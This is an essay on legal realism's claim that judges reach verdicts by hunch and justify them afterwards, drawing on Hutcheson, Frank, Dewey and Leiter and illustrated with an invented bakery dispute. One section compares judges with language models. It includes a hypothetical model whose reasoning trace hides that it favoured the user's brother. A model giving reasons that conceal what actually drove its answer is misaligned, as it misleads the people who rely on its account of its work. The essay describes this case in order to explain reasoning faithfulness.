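# Legal realism's hunch theory and the difference between reaching and justifying a verdict, in judges and in language models

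## Verdicts, opinions and the question of which comes first

Legal realists, a loose group of American law professors, practising lawyers and judges in the 1920s and 1930s, held that legal rules alone do not explain what judges decide. Two of them, the federal judge Joseph Hutcheson and the lawyer Jerome Frank, argued that a judge studies the case, feels a "hunch" about the right result, and works out the legal reasons afterwards. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom later objected that how a judge reaches a verdict is a separate question from whether good reasons support it. People now also put disputes to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and get back a verdict with an explanation. Much of the debate about judges also applies to these models, but an experimenter can run a model on the same case a thousand times and change one detail at a time, which is impossible with a judge.

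### The parts of a court decision

In an invented dispute, Ruth sells Paul the only bakery in a small town. In the contract she promises not to open a bakery in the town for five years. A year later she starts baking at home and selling the bread from a stall at the Saturday market. Paul's takings fall, and he sues.

The judge has to settle the facts of what happened, which the parties may dispute. Ruth, for example, might claim that customers left because Paul's bread got worse. Suppose the rule in this place is that courts enforce a seller's promise not to compete if its length and area are reasonable. Precedents are earlier decisions that later courts treat as authority. Paul's lawyer has found one in which a butcher sold his shop, went on selling meat from a van in the same streets, and lost. Ruth's lawyer has found one in which a barber promised his employer not to open a shop nearby,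 quit, cut hair in customers' homes, and won. The verdict is the result, which here is either that Ruth closes the stall or that she keeps it. The opinion is the text in which the judge gives legal reasons for the verdict.

The two precedents are made up, but they follow a real pattern. In *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* (2010), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter cites an observation that the realist Herman Oliphant published in 1928. Courts found a way to enforce a promise not to compete when the seller of a business had made it to the buyer, but they found a way to invalidate the same promise when an employee had made it to an employer.

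Lawyers traditionally lay out an opinion as a syllogism, with the rule as major premise, the facts as minor premise and the verdict as conclusion. Tumonis (2012), in *Legal Realism & Judicial Decision-Making*, describes this as the ideal of the rule-bound judge. The argument for Paul is that a seller who promises not to open a bakery may not sell bread to the old customers, that Ruth sells bread to the old customers, and that she has therefore broken her promise. The argument for Ruth is that "to open a bakery" means to open premises, that a market stall is not premises, and that she has therefore kept her promise. Both arguments are valid, and the whole dispute is over which major premise to start from. To choose, the judge can draw on the butcher, the barber, the wording of the contract and anything else relevant.

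A court could announce that Paul wins without explaining why. In *Logical Method and Law*, an article of December 1924, the philosopher John Dewey gave two reasons for writing an opinion. It sets out grounds, so that the decision does not look like an arbitrary command which the parties accept only because of the judge's rank. It also indicates how courts will handle similar cases, which people need to know before they sign contracts. The next baker who sells a business, for example, will want to know how courts treat market stalls.

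An opinion can serve both purposes even if the realists were right to doubt that it describes how the judge reached her decision. A reader can use it as a guide to the next case, and check it for bad arguments, without knowing whether the judge found the butcher's case before or after making up her mind.

### What formalists hold, and what people say they held

Formalism, the view that the realists attacked, holds that legal rules applied to the facts determine the verdict, at least in most cases. Leiter defines it more exactly as two claims. The first is that the law is "rationally determinate", meaning that the legal reasons a judge may properly give support only one result, at least in some important class of disputed cases, such as those that reach an appeal court. The second is that adjudication is autonomous, meaning that the judge can reach that result without drawing on moral or political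 views from outside the law.

A formalist of this kind would tell Ruth and Paul that one of the two syllogisms starts from a mistaken premise and that a careful enough judge can find out which. The formalist doesn't have to think this is easy or automatic. Most of the work is in showing why a particular rule governs the case and why certain facts matter. Leiter gives the name "Vulgar Formalism" to the much cruder view that judges do nothing except deduce, and he adds that nobody today cares to hold it. His best example of the serious version is Ronald Dworkin, who thought that a judge's duty is always to discover law that already exists.

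Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, divides the traditional outlook more finely, into four claims: judges discover law and do not make it; the law is complete, so that every legal question has a right answer; those answers are determinable; and legal inquiry is autonomous. He finds the first two claims in Joseph Beale and the last two in Christopher Columbus Langdell, whose conception of legal science the realists most wanted to overturn. Etchemendy uses two US Supreme Court decisions to show why the claim about discovery matters. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Court allowed states to mandate "equal but separate" facilities for different races. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it decided the opposite for public education. On the traditional view, segregated schools had been unlawful all along and the Court corrected an error, whereas if judges make law, the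 schools became unlawful because of *Brown*.

The division helps show how much the realists' main argument proves. They argued that ordinary legal methods yield equally good arguments for incompatible results, as they seem to for Ruth and Paul. Etchemendy replies that a right answer may still exist, and that the argument shows only that lawyers of more or less normal ability, training and resources often cannot find it. That seems logically correct, but Ruth's judge is presumably such a lawyer and so may not find the right answer in her case.

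*Balanced Realism on Judging* (Tamanaha, 2010) argues that the formalist age in American law is largely an invention. Judges from the 1870s to the 1920s are usually said to have thought of their work as pure deduction until the realists corrected them, but Tamanaha cites lawyers of the period who wrote otherwise. In 1881 William Hammond, on taking office as dean of a law school in St. Louis, said that the most honest judge knows that the authorities in his opinions often had very little to do with the decision, and that he may have looked them up only after deciding on "the general equities of the case". Wilbur Larremore wrote in 1904 that courts do what they think just and then cite the nearest favourable precedents "as pretexts". Neither man was a radical, and historians have even listed Hammond among the founders of formalism. The doubts also had a practical source. A commercial publisher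 had started printing decisions indiscriminately while legislatures passed statutes in bulk, and a lawyer could find a case to support nearly any position.

Tamanaha traces the image of the mechanical judge to an article of 1908 by Roscoe Pound, later dean of Harvard's law school, who accused American courts of reducing everything to deduction from fixed concepts. Frank and other realists took the image over, and left-leaning historians of the 1970s completed it. Tumonis agrees that the extreme view was never strong in the United States and that the realists often used it as a straw man, but he thinks formalism did prevail in continental Europe, where scholars described the judge as an expert clerk who finds the right article of the code and matches it to the facts. (Leiter regards even that as a caricature of what goes on in continental courtrooms.)

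In an abstract reprinted in Legal History Blog's *Leiter on Tamanaha, Beyond the Formalist-Realist Divide* (2010), Leiter grants that Tamanaha has a prima facie case that lawyers of the time did not generally believe in mechanical deduction. But he objects that nobody has shown how representative Tamanaha's quotations are, and that they have no bearing on whether the same lawyers accepted formalism in its serious form. Someone can reject mechanical deduction and still think that the law supplies one right answer in Ruth's case. A defence of the hunch theory therefore has to address the serious form, and refuting mechanical deduction does not count for much.

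### Holmes and Dewey

Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later sat on the US Supreme Court, turned scattered doubts like Hammond's into something closer to a theory. His 1897 paper *The Path of the Law* attacked the idea that logic is the only force at work in the law's development. Holmes had once heard an eminent judge say that he never let a decision go until he was absolutely sure it was right. He complained that people often blame dissenting judges as though one side had got its sums wrong and would agree if it took more trouble.

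Holmes argued that behind the logical form there is a judgment about the relative worth of competing policies, "often an inarticulate and unconscious judgment". His example was that a judge can always imply a condition in a contract, that is, read into it a term the parties never wrote. If the judge reads "or sell bread by any other means" into Ruth's promise, the verdict for Paul follows by strict logic. Holmes thought a judge implies such a condition because of some belief about what the community does, some opinion on policy, or some other attitude that nobody can measure exactly.

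"You can give any conclusion a logical form," Holmes wrote. That is an exaggeration for easy cases. If the contract had named market stalls, a judge would have struggled to write an opinion for Ruth. But it is about right for a case like hers, and if the judge could have written an equally rigorous opinion for the other side, the rigour of the one she did write is no evidence of why she decided as she did. Holmes did not say whether an unconscious preference fixes the verdict before any legal reasoning starts or tilts every step of reasoning that is otherwise real.

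Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, made a similar argument in the 1920s. In *The Nature of the Judicial Process* he wrote that when the reasons on each side are closely balanced, a judge's whole outlook on life must determine the choice, since judges can never see a case "with any eyes except our own".

Dewey separated reaching a verdict from justifying it, two activities that Holmes had left mixed together. He quoted Holmes's remark that "General propositions do not decide concrete cases" and explained it with a familiar syllogism: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. The jurors at Socrates' trial in Athens had to decide whether he should die on a particular date and in a particular way. Everyone accepted that he was mortal, but no general premise could settle that decision. For Dewey, the syllogism displays the results of thinking and has nothing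 to do with the operation of thinking.

Thinking, as Dewey described it, starts from a confused situation and a vague anticipation of a conclusion, or of several rival ones. The thinker then looks for principles and facts that would support it or help to choose among the rivals. A lawyer, for example, begins with the result the client wants, sifts the facts for a favourable account, and searches the reported cases for rules to fit. Learning more of the rules changes which facts look important to her, and she may change her mind about the rules as she learns more of the facts. Dewey used this example to show that premises and conclusion take shape together. He did not offer the lawyer as a model of good method, because she is committed to one side from the start.

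Dewey's account differs from the hunch theory that followed five years later, though the two are easy to confuse. Dewey uses the word "hunch" for action without deliberation, which he contrasts with decisions that come out of inquiry. The anticipated conclusion in his account is vague and open to revision, whereas a hunch in the stronger sense would already be the verdict.

Dewey treats writing the opinion as a different activity from reaching the verdict, with a different logic. During the search for a decision, the case has two sides and may still surprise the judge. Exposition begins once the matter is closed and is meant to show how the grounds connect to the result. He thought this indispensable, and even guessed that human beings first developed logic because other people kept demanding reasons of them. But judges cannot wholly exclude the personal element, and the decision has to look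 impersonal, so they may be tempted to replace the reasoning that produced the conclusion with phrases that merely look rigorous. Dewey did not say how often they do this. Neither he nor Holmes had systematically observed judges at work, and Dewey called his facts commonplace.

### The same dispute before a language model

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program selects one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. To have a model decide Ruth's case, someone types in the facts, the rule and the two precedents and asks for a verdict with reasons. The model produces both word by word, so their order on the page is the order in which they were produced, which is not necessarily true of a judge's opinion. If the verdict comes first, the explanation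 cannot have helped to produce it, because it did not exist yet. (The explanation may still be accurate, if the computation behind the verdict depended on the same considerations.) If the reasons come first, the model computes the verdict with those reasons as part of its input. They may have determined the verdict, or the model might have reached the same one without them.

Many current models produce a long stretch of text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. For Ruth's case, the trace might compare the stall with the butcher's van, turn to the barber, return to the wording of the promise, and decide for Paul. Developers train models to write traces because models solve more hard problems with them, and each written step is available as input to later steps. A trace looks like a judge's private notes, and the tidy explanation in the final answer is closer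 to the opinion. This comparison assumes that the trace records how the model reached its answer, which needs testing because the trace is itself output, and the model does a great deal of computation that the trace need not reflect.

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose the model decides for Paul after a trace about the butcher's van, but would have decided for Ruth if the user had not mentioned being Paul's brother. If the brother does not appear in the trace, the trace is unfaithful, even if the argument about the van is good. Similarly, a judge can write a sound opinion without having decided for the reasons in it. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee a good verdict, because a model can set out a poor argument that really did lead to its answer.

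We can ask three questions about the verdict on Ruth's stall, whether a judge or a model reaches it. Does the verdict form before the reasons, along with them, or only once they are complete? Is it influenced by the wording of the promise, the precedents, the decider's politics, or something as irrelevant as whose brother is asking? And do the stated reasons support it, so that a reader who knew nothing of how it came about would have grounds to accept it?

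## Hutcheson and Frank: the verdict first, the reasons afterwards

Joseph Hutcheson told his colleagues that he decided hard cases by feeling. By then he had practised law for eighteen years and sat as a federal trial judge in Texas for eleven. Holmes and Dewey had written about how judges think in general, but Hutcheson (1929), in *The Judgment Intuitive*, described his own habits step by step and claimed that his fellow judges had the same ones.

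Hutcheson first met the idea as a joke when he was a very young lawyer. At the end of a difficult trial, a learned judge said that he could not use his "little, small dice" because of modern prejudice, and that he would therefore go away, brood over the case and wait for his hunch. The dice come from the sixteenth-century French comic writer François Rabelais, whose Judge Bridlegoose reads every document in a lawsuit several times, piles the defendant's bags of papers at one end of a table and the plaintiff's at the other, and then throws dice to choose the winner. He uses large dice if there are few bags and small ones if there are many. Hutcheson had learned at university to think of a judge as a "cold logic engine". In those days he regarded intuition as a kind of dice-throwing, and both as kinds of judgment "of and by an ass", and he thought the joke a very poor one.

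By 1929 Hutcheson claimed to follow Bridlegoose's procedure himself, except that he used rules of thumb in place of the large dice and hunches in place of the small ones. The comparison is more awkward for him than he admits, because Bridlegoose reads the case papers thoroughly but his reading has no effect on how the dice fall. A judge's hunch is better than dice only if what the judge has read somehow influences it.

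### From the record to the opinion

Hutcheson used the rules of thumb for plain cases, which he decided more or less offhand. If Ruth's contract had mentioned market stalls, he would presumably have ruled for Paul quickly. He relied on a hunch only in a case that "turns upon a hairsbreadth of law or of fact", and only after he had read the evidence, the lawyers' written arguments and the authorities and thought about them deliberately. Then he let his imagination range, brooded, and waited for a flash that connected the question with an answer. Once he had a verdict, he looked through the law's categories, such as landlord and tenant or principal and agent, for one that would support it, and wrote the opinion. In Ruth's case, he might feel that Paul should win and afterwards settle on the category of a seller's promise, which would let him rely on the butcher's case.

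His main example is a patent case. Courts had to separate real inventions from improvements that any skilled mechanic would have made, and nobody had found a clear way to do it. One side argued that the device was an invention of the highest order, and the other that it was a mere mechanical advance. Hutcheson told the lawyers that he would read everything and then give his mind time to "hunch it out". He expected his mind to flash in answer if there was a flash of invention in the device, and otherwise to plod along and find only mechanics. One lawyer, who worked by hunches himself, thanked him in open court for saying so, while the other looked impatient. The hunch came, and Hutcheson found that the device was an invention and that the defendant had infringed the patent. He then wrote an opinion that he cheerfully describes as wordy support for the hunch. Both sides accepted the result,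 and he supposed that the hunch had satisfied one lawyer and the reasoning the other.

Both sides accepted the verdict, but that doesn't show it was right. Hutcheson relied on his own excitement about the device, and a judge who found machinery boring might have seen no invention in it. Roberts, a treatise writer, had complained that courts' reasons in doubtful patent cases looked like guesses, which could not guide the next court, and wanted to replace them with objective tests. Hutcheson replied that the experts contradict each other about everything, including whether anyone had used the device before, so no objective test can be relied on for a just decision. This may well be true of many patent cases, but it doesn't show that the flash is any better than Roberts's tests at identifying inventions.

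Hutcheson's account of collisions at sea is more convincing. Each crew swears to whatever helps its own ship, and he had found that clever liars often make the best witnesses. So he reconciled as much of the testimony as he could and replayed the accident in his head, putting each person where that person's own testimony placed him and looking for the point at which the story broke down. He might do this many times without success before a hunch suggested a different arrangement of the ships and people. He would then run the scene again to see whether it worked. The hunch here is a hypothesis, and rerunning the scene tests it. In the patent case, as he tells it, nothing after the hunch could have shown it to be wrong, because he was then searching for support. He uses the word "hunch" for both, and the patent case seems to get much of its plausibility from cases like the collisions.

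The search for a category does put some pressure on the judge. Hutcheson says a judge who cannot find one that at least appears to support his view "will feel uncomfortable". The judge may sometimes come close to inventing a category, but he can never quite do it, because a new category has to connect with the ones around it. A judge who feels that Paul should win needs the butcher's case or something near it. Hutcheson gives no example in which this discomfort made him change a verdict. He also says that a judge does and should decide a difficult case only when he has the feeling, whether or not he can produce legally acceptable reasons.

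Hutcheson had known judges who could decide cases but could not explain their decisions. Their judgments were among the soundest, though their opinions were among the dullest, and when higher courts upheld their verdicts, it was hardly ever for the reasons they had given. He compares them to an inventor who cannot explain his invention. If he is right about such people, there can be good reasons for a verdict that the judge who reached it cannot state, and someone else can find them later.

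### Radin, and why judges ought to decide this way

Hutcheson took much of this from Max Radin, a law professor who had published an article on judicial decision in 1925. In Hutcheson's summary, Radin's judge hears the case, decides which way it ought to go, and then looks for a legal category that fits it. A result seems desirable to him because his training, experience and general point of view make it look like the right legal consequence of the facts. He struggles to state the reasons in a way that critics will accept.

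Hutcheson then asks what Radin can mean except that the judge decides by feeling, and that reasoning appears only in the opinion. When Jerome Frank quoted this sentence the next year, he left out the question and presented the words as Hutcheson's plain statement of how judges decide. Hutcheson did endorse this view, but it overstates Radin's, since Hutcheson had just reported Radin as saying that the judge "feels or thinks" that a result is desirable. It also overstates Hutcheson's account of his own practice, in which he reasons about the material before the hunch arrives.

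Hutcheson added that this way of judging "ought to be true", because reasoning about practical matters never achieves much without an impulse behind it. A lawyer's wish to win makes her dig for precedents and press them on the judge. The judge cannot wish for either side to win, so he must become an advocate for the just solution, with "a roving commission" to find it. He follows his hunches wherever they lead, while a lawyer follows only those that help her client.

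This shows that a judge needs to care about getting the answer right, but not that the answer must come before the reasons. Ruth's judge could care a great deal and still have no opinion until she had compared the stall with the butcher's van. Hutcheson could have made a better argument from a warning he quotes from a Supreme Court case, that lawyers who debate in artificial terms may give something a technical name and then deduce consequences that have nothing to do with why the name applied. A judge who decides that Ruth has "opened a bakery", and deduces the rest, may never ask what the promise was supposed to protect. A feeling that the result is wrong could make the judge go back and ask. But the hunch would then be one check on the reasoning among others, which is a smaller role than Hutcheson gives it.

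### Frank's stronger claim

Frank (1930), in *Law and the Modern Mind*, turned this account of hard cases into a theory of judging in general. He held that people usually start with a more or less vague conclusion and then look for premises to support it. He said psychologists had found this in ordinary thinking, and that judges are human and don't acquire a new way of thinking by putting on a robe. This argument gives good reason to doubt that judges are an exception, but it is weak evidence of what they do, because their years of training are meant to change how they handle such questions.

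Frank quoted Hutcheson at length and called his account an approximately correct description of "how all judges do their thinking". But Frank left out the plain cases that Hutcheson decided by rule of thumb.

Frank's theory is milder than its reputation in another respect. He says that someone who cannot find acceptable premises for a conclusion will reject it and look for another, "unless he is arbitrary or mad". So if Ruth's judge initially favors Paul but finds that she can't honestly extend the butcher's case to a market stall, she will change her mind. The search for reasons can then alter the verdict, and Frank's judge comes to resemble Dewey's lawyer, whose premises and conclusion take shape together. The more often the search fails, the further this is from "verdict first, reasons afterwards". Frank thought that a judge who wanted a result could nearly always find an authority for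 it, but he didn't try to count the failures.

Frank borrowed the psychologists' word rationalisation, which means giving reasons for a conclusion that those reasons did not produce. People who rationalise usually don't know they are doing it. One of his examples is the Sherman Act, a law of 1890 that prohibited every contract in restraint of trade. Between 1896 and 1904, the US Supreme Court repeatedly refused to read this as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints, while Justice White dissented. By 1911 several judges had died or resigned, and White had a majority. He announced that only unreasonable restraints were illegal and insisted that the Court had been applying this rule all along. Many people took him for a hypocrite, but Frank thought he was sincere, and a victim of the general belief that judges do not change the law. White's opinion misdescribes the law's history, but it doesn't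 show how he came to his view in the 1890s, and he may have reasoned his way to it.

### What gives a judge a hunch

Frank wrote that "whatever produces the judge's hunches makes the law," and he looked for their causes. He included legal rules, because a rule can suggest a hunch and help the judge check one. He also included political and economic prejudices, though he thought these too crude to explain much. He was more interested in private reactions. A judge's past might have left him with feelings for or against blonde women, men with beards, Southerners, plumbers or ministers, and a witness's cough might bring back a memory that makes him trust the witness less. Such a reaction can conflict with his politics, as when someone prejudiced against a group makes an exception for a member he likes.

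These reactions affect the judge long before he asks who should win. Lawyers know that a witness reports her own fallible judgment of what happened, and Frank pointed out that the judge's view of the witness is fallible too. He has to see and hear her, remember what she said and decide whether to believe it, and he can make mistakes at each step. Suppose Paul's cousin testifies that old customers told him they now buy from the stall. If the judge finds the cousin irritating and therefore disbelieves him, the opinion will say that Paul failed to prove his loss, and it may then apply the law correctly. A reader who checks the syllogism will not find the irritation, because it influenced the minor premise, the finding that Paul had not proved his loss.

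To show how bad witnesses can be, Frank retold an experiment by the criminologist Franz von Liszt in Berlin. During a seminar, two students acted out a rehearsed quarrel in which one drew a revolver, and it went off as Liszt stepped between them. Liszt asked some of the other students to write down immediately what had happened, while others wrote their reports a day or a week later or answered questions about it. He divided the scene into fourteen parts and counted omissions, additions and alterations as mistakes. In the best report 26% of the statements were wrong, and in the worst 80%. Students attributed words to people who had said nothing. The percentages don't apply to a judge, who listens to testimony for hours and can read a transcript afterwards, although the transcript leaves out the witness's tone and manner. But they make it hard to believe that a judge simply receives the facts.

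Frank also thought that judges settle the facts and the rule together, through one general hunch, so a judge who has begun to feel that Paul should win will tend to believe Paul's cousin as well. He defended this view in a two-part article against the legal scholars Roscoe Pound and John Dickinson, who separated "law", meaning rules, from the judge's discretion. Dickinson had come to accept that rules and discretion belong to a single process of deciding, but he still thought an outsider could forecast decisions quite safely by imagining a judge faced with the rules. In *Are Judges Human?*, Frank (1931) replied that nobody knows how large a part the rules play in that process, and that psychology was years away from letting anyone put himself in a judge's place.

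Frank's opponents usually objected that talk of the judge's personality meant a return to "Cadi justice", in which an Islamic judge sits at the city gate and decides as he pleases. Frank answered that such judges were supposed to apply a body of religious law and were no freer to follow a whim than American ones. That is a fair reply to the insult, but it doesn't address the worry behind it. He addressed that worry better in a 1948 preface to his book, where he compared himself to a doctor who publicises a disease because he wants people to cure it.

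*Law and the Modern Mind* was best known for another psychological claim. Frank asked why lawyers and the public still believe that law is, or could be, almost completely certain, when it plainly isn't. He answered that a small child finds the world frightening and relies on a father who seems to know everything and lays down definite rules. The child later discovers that the father makes mistakes, but the wish for such a person survives into adult life, and the law, with its rules and punishments, is an easy substitute. Frank said repeatedly that this was a partial explanation. He listed fourteen others and admitted that, for emphasis, he was treating this one as the only cause.

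Frank did not test the theory directly on lawyers. He relied on general work in child psychology, including Jean Piaget's, and on the resemblance between a father and a judge. People also have more ordinary reasons to want the law to be certain, such as wanting to know before they buy a bakery whether the seller can set up a stall outside. But the theory is about why people believe in legal certainty, so even if it is wrong, Frank could still be right that judges start from conclusions.

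### Clear rules and disputed facts

Frank had been an appeal court judge for seven years when he wrote the 1948 preface, in which he divided the realists into two groups. "Rule sceptics" doubted that judges followed the rules stated in their opinions, and hoped to find better rules by studying what appeal courts do. "Fact sceptics", among whom he put himself, thought that the main source of uncertainty was the trial court, where someone has to decide which witness to believe. Appeal courts seldom correct mistakes about whom to believe, because they work from a printed record and usually accept the trial court's version of the facts.

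In the second part of *Are Judges Human?*, a landlord shows his lawyer a lease that ends on 2 January 1932 and asks whether he can then evict the tenant, Johnson. The rule and the lease are both clear. If Johnson doesn't defend the case, or defends it without disputing the facts, the landlord will almost certainly win. But Johnson may bring witnesses to say that the landlord agreed to renew, and they may be honest, mistaken or lying. Frank says the lawyer cannot tell what will happen in that case. He made the same point with promissory notes, written promises to pay a sum of money. Judge Alpha believes one set of witnesses and decides for the holder of the note, while Judge Beta believes the other set and would decide for the person who signed it, yet their opinions contain identical rules.

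This may be the best argument in Frank's work on courts. It does not depend on hunches, so it would hold even if he were completely wrong that conclusions come before premises. Even if Alpha and Beta reason as a formalist would want, from the rule and the facts to the verdict, without any feeling about the result, they will still disagree if they believe different witnesses. So the verdict can depend on which judge hears the case, even if the law supplies one right answer for every set of facts, as the serious version of formalism holds.

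Dickinson's counterexample was a will with only one witness's signature, in a place where the statute requires two. He said the rule works like a guillotine there, and that such cases rarely reach a court because the rule is so clear. Frank answered that people can always raise a question of fact, such as whether a signature is genuine. That answer is much weaker for a will with one signature than for a will with two. Frank also thought that precise rules may cause litigation, because a dishonest witness can learn from them what to say. He told of a judge who explained in court that, in the light of some Missouri decisions, the plaintiff would win if her father had promised her the house in return for coming to live with him. The plaintiff's maid then took the stand again and quoted the father as saying "In the light of these Missouri decisions, daughter...", repeating the judge's own phrase.

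Frank rightly complained that Dickinson had not counted the cases in which clear rules settle the matter, but Frank had no figures either. His belief that a surprising number of witnesses depart from the truth came from his experience and from conversations with trial lawyers. In 1948 he conceded that good lawyers can guess the outcome of most appeals when the facts are undisputed, which limits the theory considerably. If nobody disputes what Ruth sold or where she sold it, and the only question is what "open a bakery" means, Frank's scepticism about facts hardly applies to her case.

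### Trained feeling or private reaction

Both men thought the hunch comes before the opinion, but they would give Ruth different advice about her judge. Hutcheson thought of the hunch as a skill. He found the same faculty in scientists and in the best gamblers, detectives and lawyers, and he quoted a passage that credits a "prepared imagination" for Newton's step from a falling apple to a falling moon. For Hutcheson, a judge prepares through long practice and study of the case, so Ruth should want an experienced judge with plenty of time. Frank thought a judge's hunches come from his "entire life-history", of which experience of the law is only a small part, so it would also help Ruth to know how her judge feels about bakers.

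One weakness of Hutcheson's comparison is that judges get less feedback on their hunches than gamblers or scientists do. A gambler who misjudges the odds loses money, and a scientist can check a hunch against an experiment, but a judge rarely learns whether the ships collided as he pictured it. An appeal court may reverse him, but it will seldom correct his view of the facts, so he can go on having confident and mistaken hunches for a whole career. Eleven years on the bench are therefore weaker evidence of skill than eleven years of gambling, though this doesn't prove that judges' hunches are unreliable.

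Frank was less hopeful about judges as they were, but thought they could improve by examining themselves. In a 1943 judicial opinion, he wrote that a conscientious judge should become aware of his private biases and so cancel their effect. He reprinted this in the 1948 preface, a few pages after describing the same sort of reactions, to red-haired women or to men with nervous tics, as "biases of which no one can be aware". These claims contradict each other. Perhaps a judge can notice some of his biases and not others, but then self-examination might also make him wrongly confident that he has dealt with the problem.

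They also disagreed about what an opinion is for. Hutcheson joked about his own opinions, but he thought that one written while the judge still has the feeling that produced the verdict can guide later judges. Frank thought that the text makes no difference to the parties, who care about who won, and is one of many influences on the next judge. He thought that opinions as judges write them hide the real process, even from their writers, and he hoped that judges would one day annotate them with the personal experiences that had swayed them. It is not obvious that this would help the next baker, because a page about the judge's childhood in a bread shop would not tell her how courts will treat market stalls.

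### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence is what judges and lawyers said about themselves or their colleagues. Frank cited Hutcheson and also James Kent, a famous New York judge of a century earlier. Kent wrote in a private letter that he first mastered the facts and saw where justice lay, then searched the authorities and almost always found principles to suit him. Frank also cited S. S. Gregory, a former president of the American Bar Association, who advised lawyers to "make the judge want to decide in your favor" and only then cite precedents. Hutcheson quoted, by way of Cardozo, an American judge who said people would stone him in the street if they knew he listened to all the evidence and arguments and then waited until he felt one way or the other.

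Such confessions deserve some weight because these people had nothing obvious to gain by making them, but they show less than their admirers suppose. Kent claimed only that "the moral sense decided the court half the time", and he admitted that a technical rule occasionally got in his way. Hutcheson's passage from Cardozo includes a remark by the psychologist William James that once we have a conclusion, we have forgotten most of the steps that led to it. Hutcheson says that after the decision the way to it is "wholly lost to view". If so, a judge who remembers a sudden flash cannot rule out that legal reasoning produced it. The answer may well come all at once after days of comparing the van with the stall, and the comparison may still be what produced it.

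Frank's own psychology gives us further reason to be careful with what judges write in articles and private letters about how they decide. He cites Piaget's finding that a child who has solved a problem cannot say how, and instead makes up a method that would lead to the answer. Frank used this to explain why lawyers look so little into the motives behind judges' thinking, but it also applies to judges' accounts of themselves. A judge who has come to believe in hunches may remember one that never happened.

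Two pieces of Frank's evidence do not rely on introspection. One is a survey of minor criminal cases in New York City from 1914 to 1916. One magistrate discharged only one of the 546 people who came before him charged with intoxication, while another found 531 of 673 not guilty. In vagrancy cases, the magistrates' discharge rates ranged from 4.5% to 79%. Frank does not say how cases were assigned, so some of the variation may come from differences between the defendants, but it is hard to believe that all of it does. The survey is good evidence that the verdict depends on who decides, but it does not show whether the verdict comes before the reasons, since a magistrate who began with a very broad definition of drunkenness and applied it consistently could also convict nearly everyone.

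The other is a study of drunk drivers by a law professor named Tulin. A man drives recklessly while drunk and badly injures someone, and prosecutors charge him with assault with intent to kill. Courts in some states held that this crime requires an actual purpose to kill, while courts in others held that reckless disregard for people's lives is enough. Georgia, which took the broad view, had a mild penalty for reckless driving, and Iowa, which took the narrow view, had a much heavier one. By reading "intent" differently, the courts of both states could punish the same behaviour about equally. Frank concluded that the courts had begun with the punishment they wanted.

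This is better evidence than any of the confessions because it comes from comparing what courts did, but it isn't conclusive. A Georgia court could have argued openly that the legislature must have meant the assault statute to cover the worst drivers, since it had set such a low penalty for reckless driving. That would be a familiar kind of legal argument. The study also fits badly with Frank's emphasis on private reactions, because the Georgia judges' decisions followed a pattern even though the judges presumably had different childhoods and personal biases.

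### Patterns among judges

Such patterns are central to Brian Leiter's reading of the realists. In *Rethinking Legal Realism* (1997), he complains of the "Frankification" of the movement, meaning that most people now take Frank's version for the whole of it. Ronald Dworkin, for example, described the realists as saying that judges decide by their own political or moral tastes and then choose a rule as a rationalisation. According to Leiter, the realists agreed that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case, and to what seems fair on those facts, rather than to legal rules. Hardly any of them thought that rules never make a difference. Most also held that the causes of these responses are common to many judges, so a lawyer who knows the facts can often predict the verdict.

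Ruth's case shows the difference. Courts enforced promises not to compete made by sellers of businesses, but not those made by employees. Leiter gives Herman Oliphant's explanation that enforcing the sellers' promises made economic sense, while the guild rules of the time disfavoured the employees' promises. Ruth sold a business, so on Oliphant's account Paul will probably win, whatever the judge thinks of Ruth's voice.

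Karl Llewellyn, another leading realist, found a less obvious pattern in New York. The courts there had a rule that a buyer who rejects goods and formally states his objections gives up any others. In some cases they applied it very harshly, to buyers who may not have known about the other defects. Llewellyn found from the facts that in each of these cases the market price had fallen and the buyer wanted to get out of a bad bargain. The courts were using a rule about objections to make buyers keep their word. So the reasons in the opinions were rationalisations, much as Hutcheson and Frank would expect, but anyone who knew about the prices could have predicted the verdicts. Frank's inference from hidden causes to unpredictable verdicts therefore holds only if the causes differ from judge to judge and outsiders cannot discover them.

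Leiter puts Hutcheson in the same wing of the movement as Frank, and Radin in the other wing with Oliphant and Llewellyn. This seems wrong for Hutcheson. He took his account of where hunches come from from Radin, who traced them to training, experience and general outlook. Radin's judge knows the standard kinds of business deal from his own life as a citizen and a lawyer, and judges share much of that background. Hutcheson resembles Frank in writing about the inner life of a single judge and in showing no interest in predicting decisions, but nothing in his article suggests that a witness's cough might decide a patent case. Leiter points out that even Frank did not think judges were free to choose whatever they like. Frank thought that everything a judge decides has causes, but that neither the judge nor anyone else can trace them.

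Leiter's correction has limits that he partly acknowledges. The realists he describes took their best examples from commercial law, where a judge may well share the merchants' idea of fair dealing. They had much less to say about constitutional cases, where judges, like everyone else, disagree about what is fair. They also barely explained why judges respond alike, and they had no good explanation for the New York magistrates, who responded differently from one another. Judges could share some responses with the whole profession and others only with judges of the same politics or background, and telling these apart would require knowing something about each judge. In 1935 the realist Felix Cohen complained that no publication set out the political, economic and professional backgrounds of American judges.

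## The attitudinal model: predicting votes from political values

American political scientists later did for the Supreme Court roughly what Cohen had asked for. They recorded each justice's votes, measured each justice's politics, and checked whether the politics predicted the votes. The best-known theory from this work is the attitudinal model, which Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth published in 1993 and revised in 2002. In *Models of Decision Making*, a chapter of the revised book, Segal and Spaeth (2002) write that the Court decides a dispute by setting the facts of the case against the justices' ideological attitudes and values. They summarize the model by saying that William Rehnquist voted as he did because he was extremely conservative, and Thurgood Marshall because he was extremely liberal.

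Segal and Spaeth trace the attitudinal model back to Llewellyn and Frank. According to the rival "legal model", the justices follow precedent, the plain meaning of the text and the intentions of the people who wrote it. Segal and Spaeth answer with the realists' argument that both sides can usually find legal support. Unless someone can measure in advance whose legal arguments are better, the legal model fits every possible verdict and so explains none. That is a good reason for a scientist to look for another explanation, but the better argument may still have a large effect that nobody knows how to measure.

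Like Frank, Segal and Spaeth think the opinion rationalises the vote. But they attribute the vote to politics rather than to the private reactions Frank emphasised, and they think politics explains most of what the justices do.

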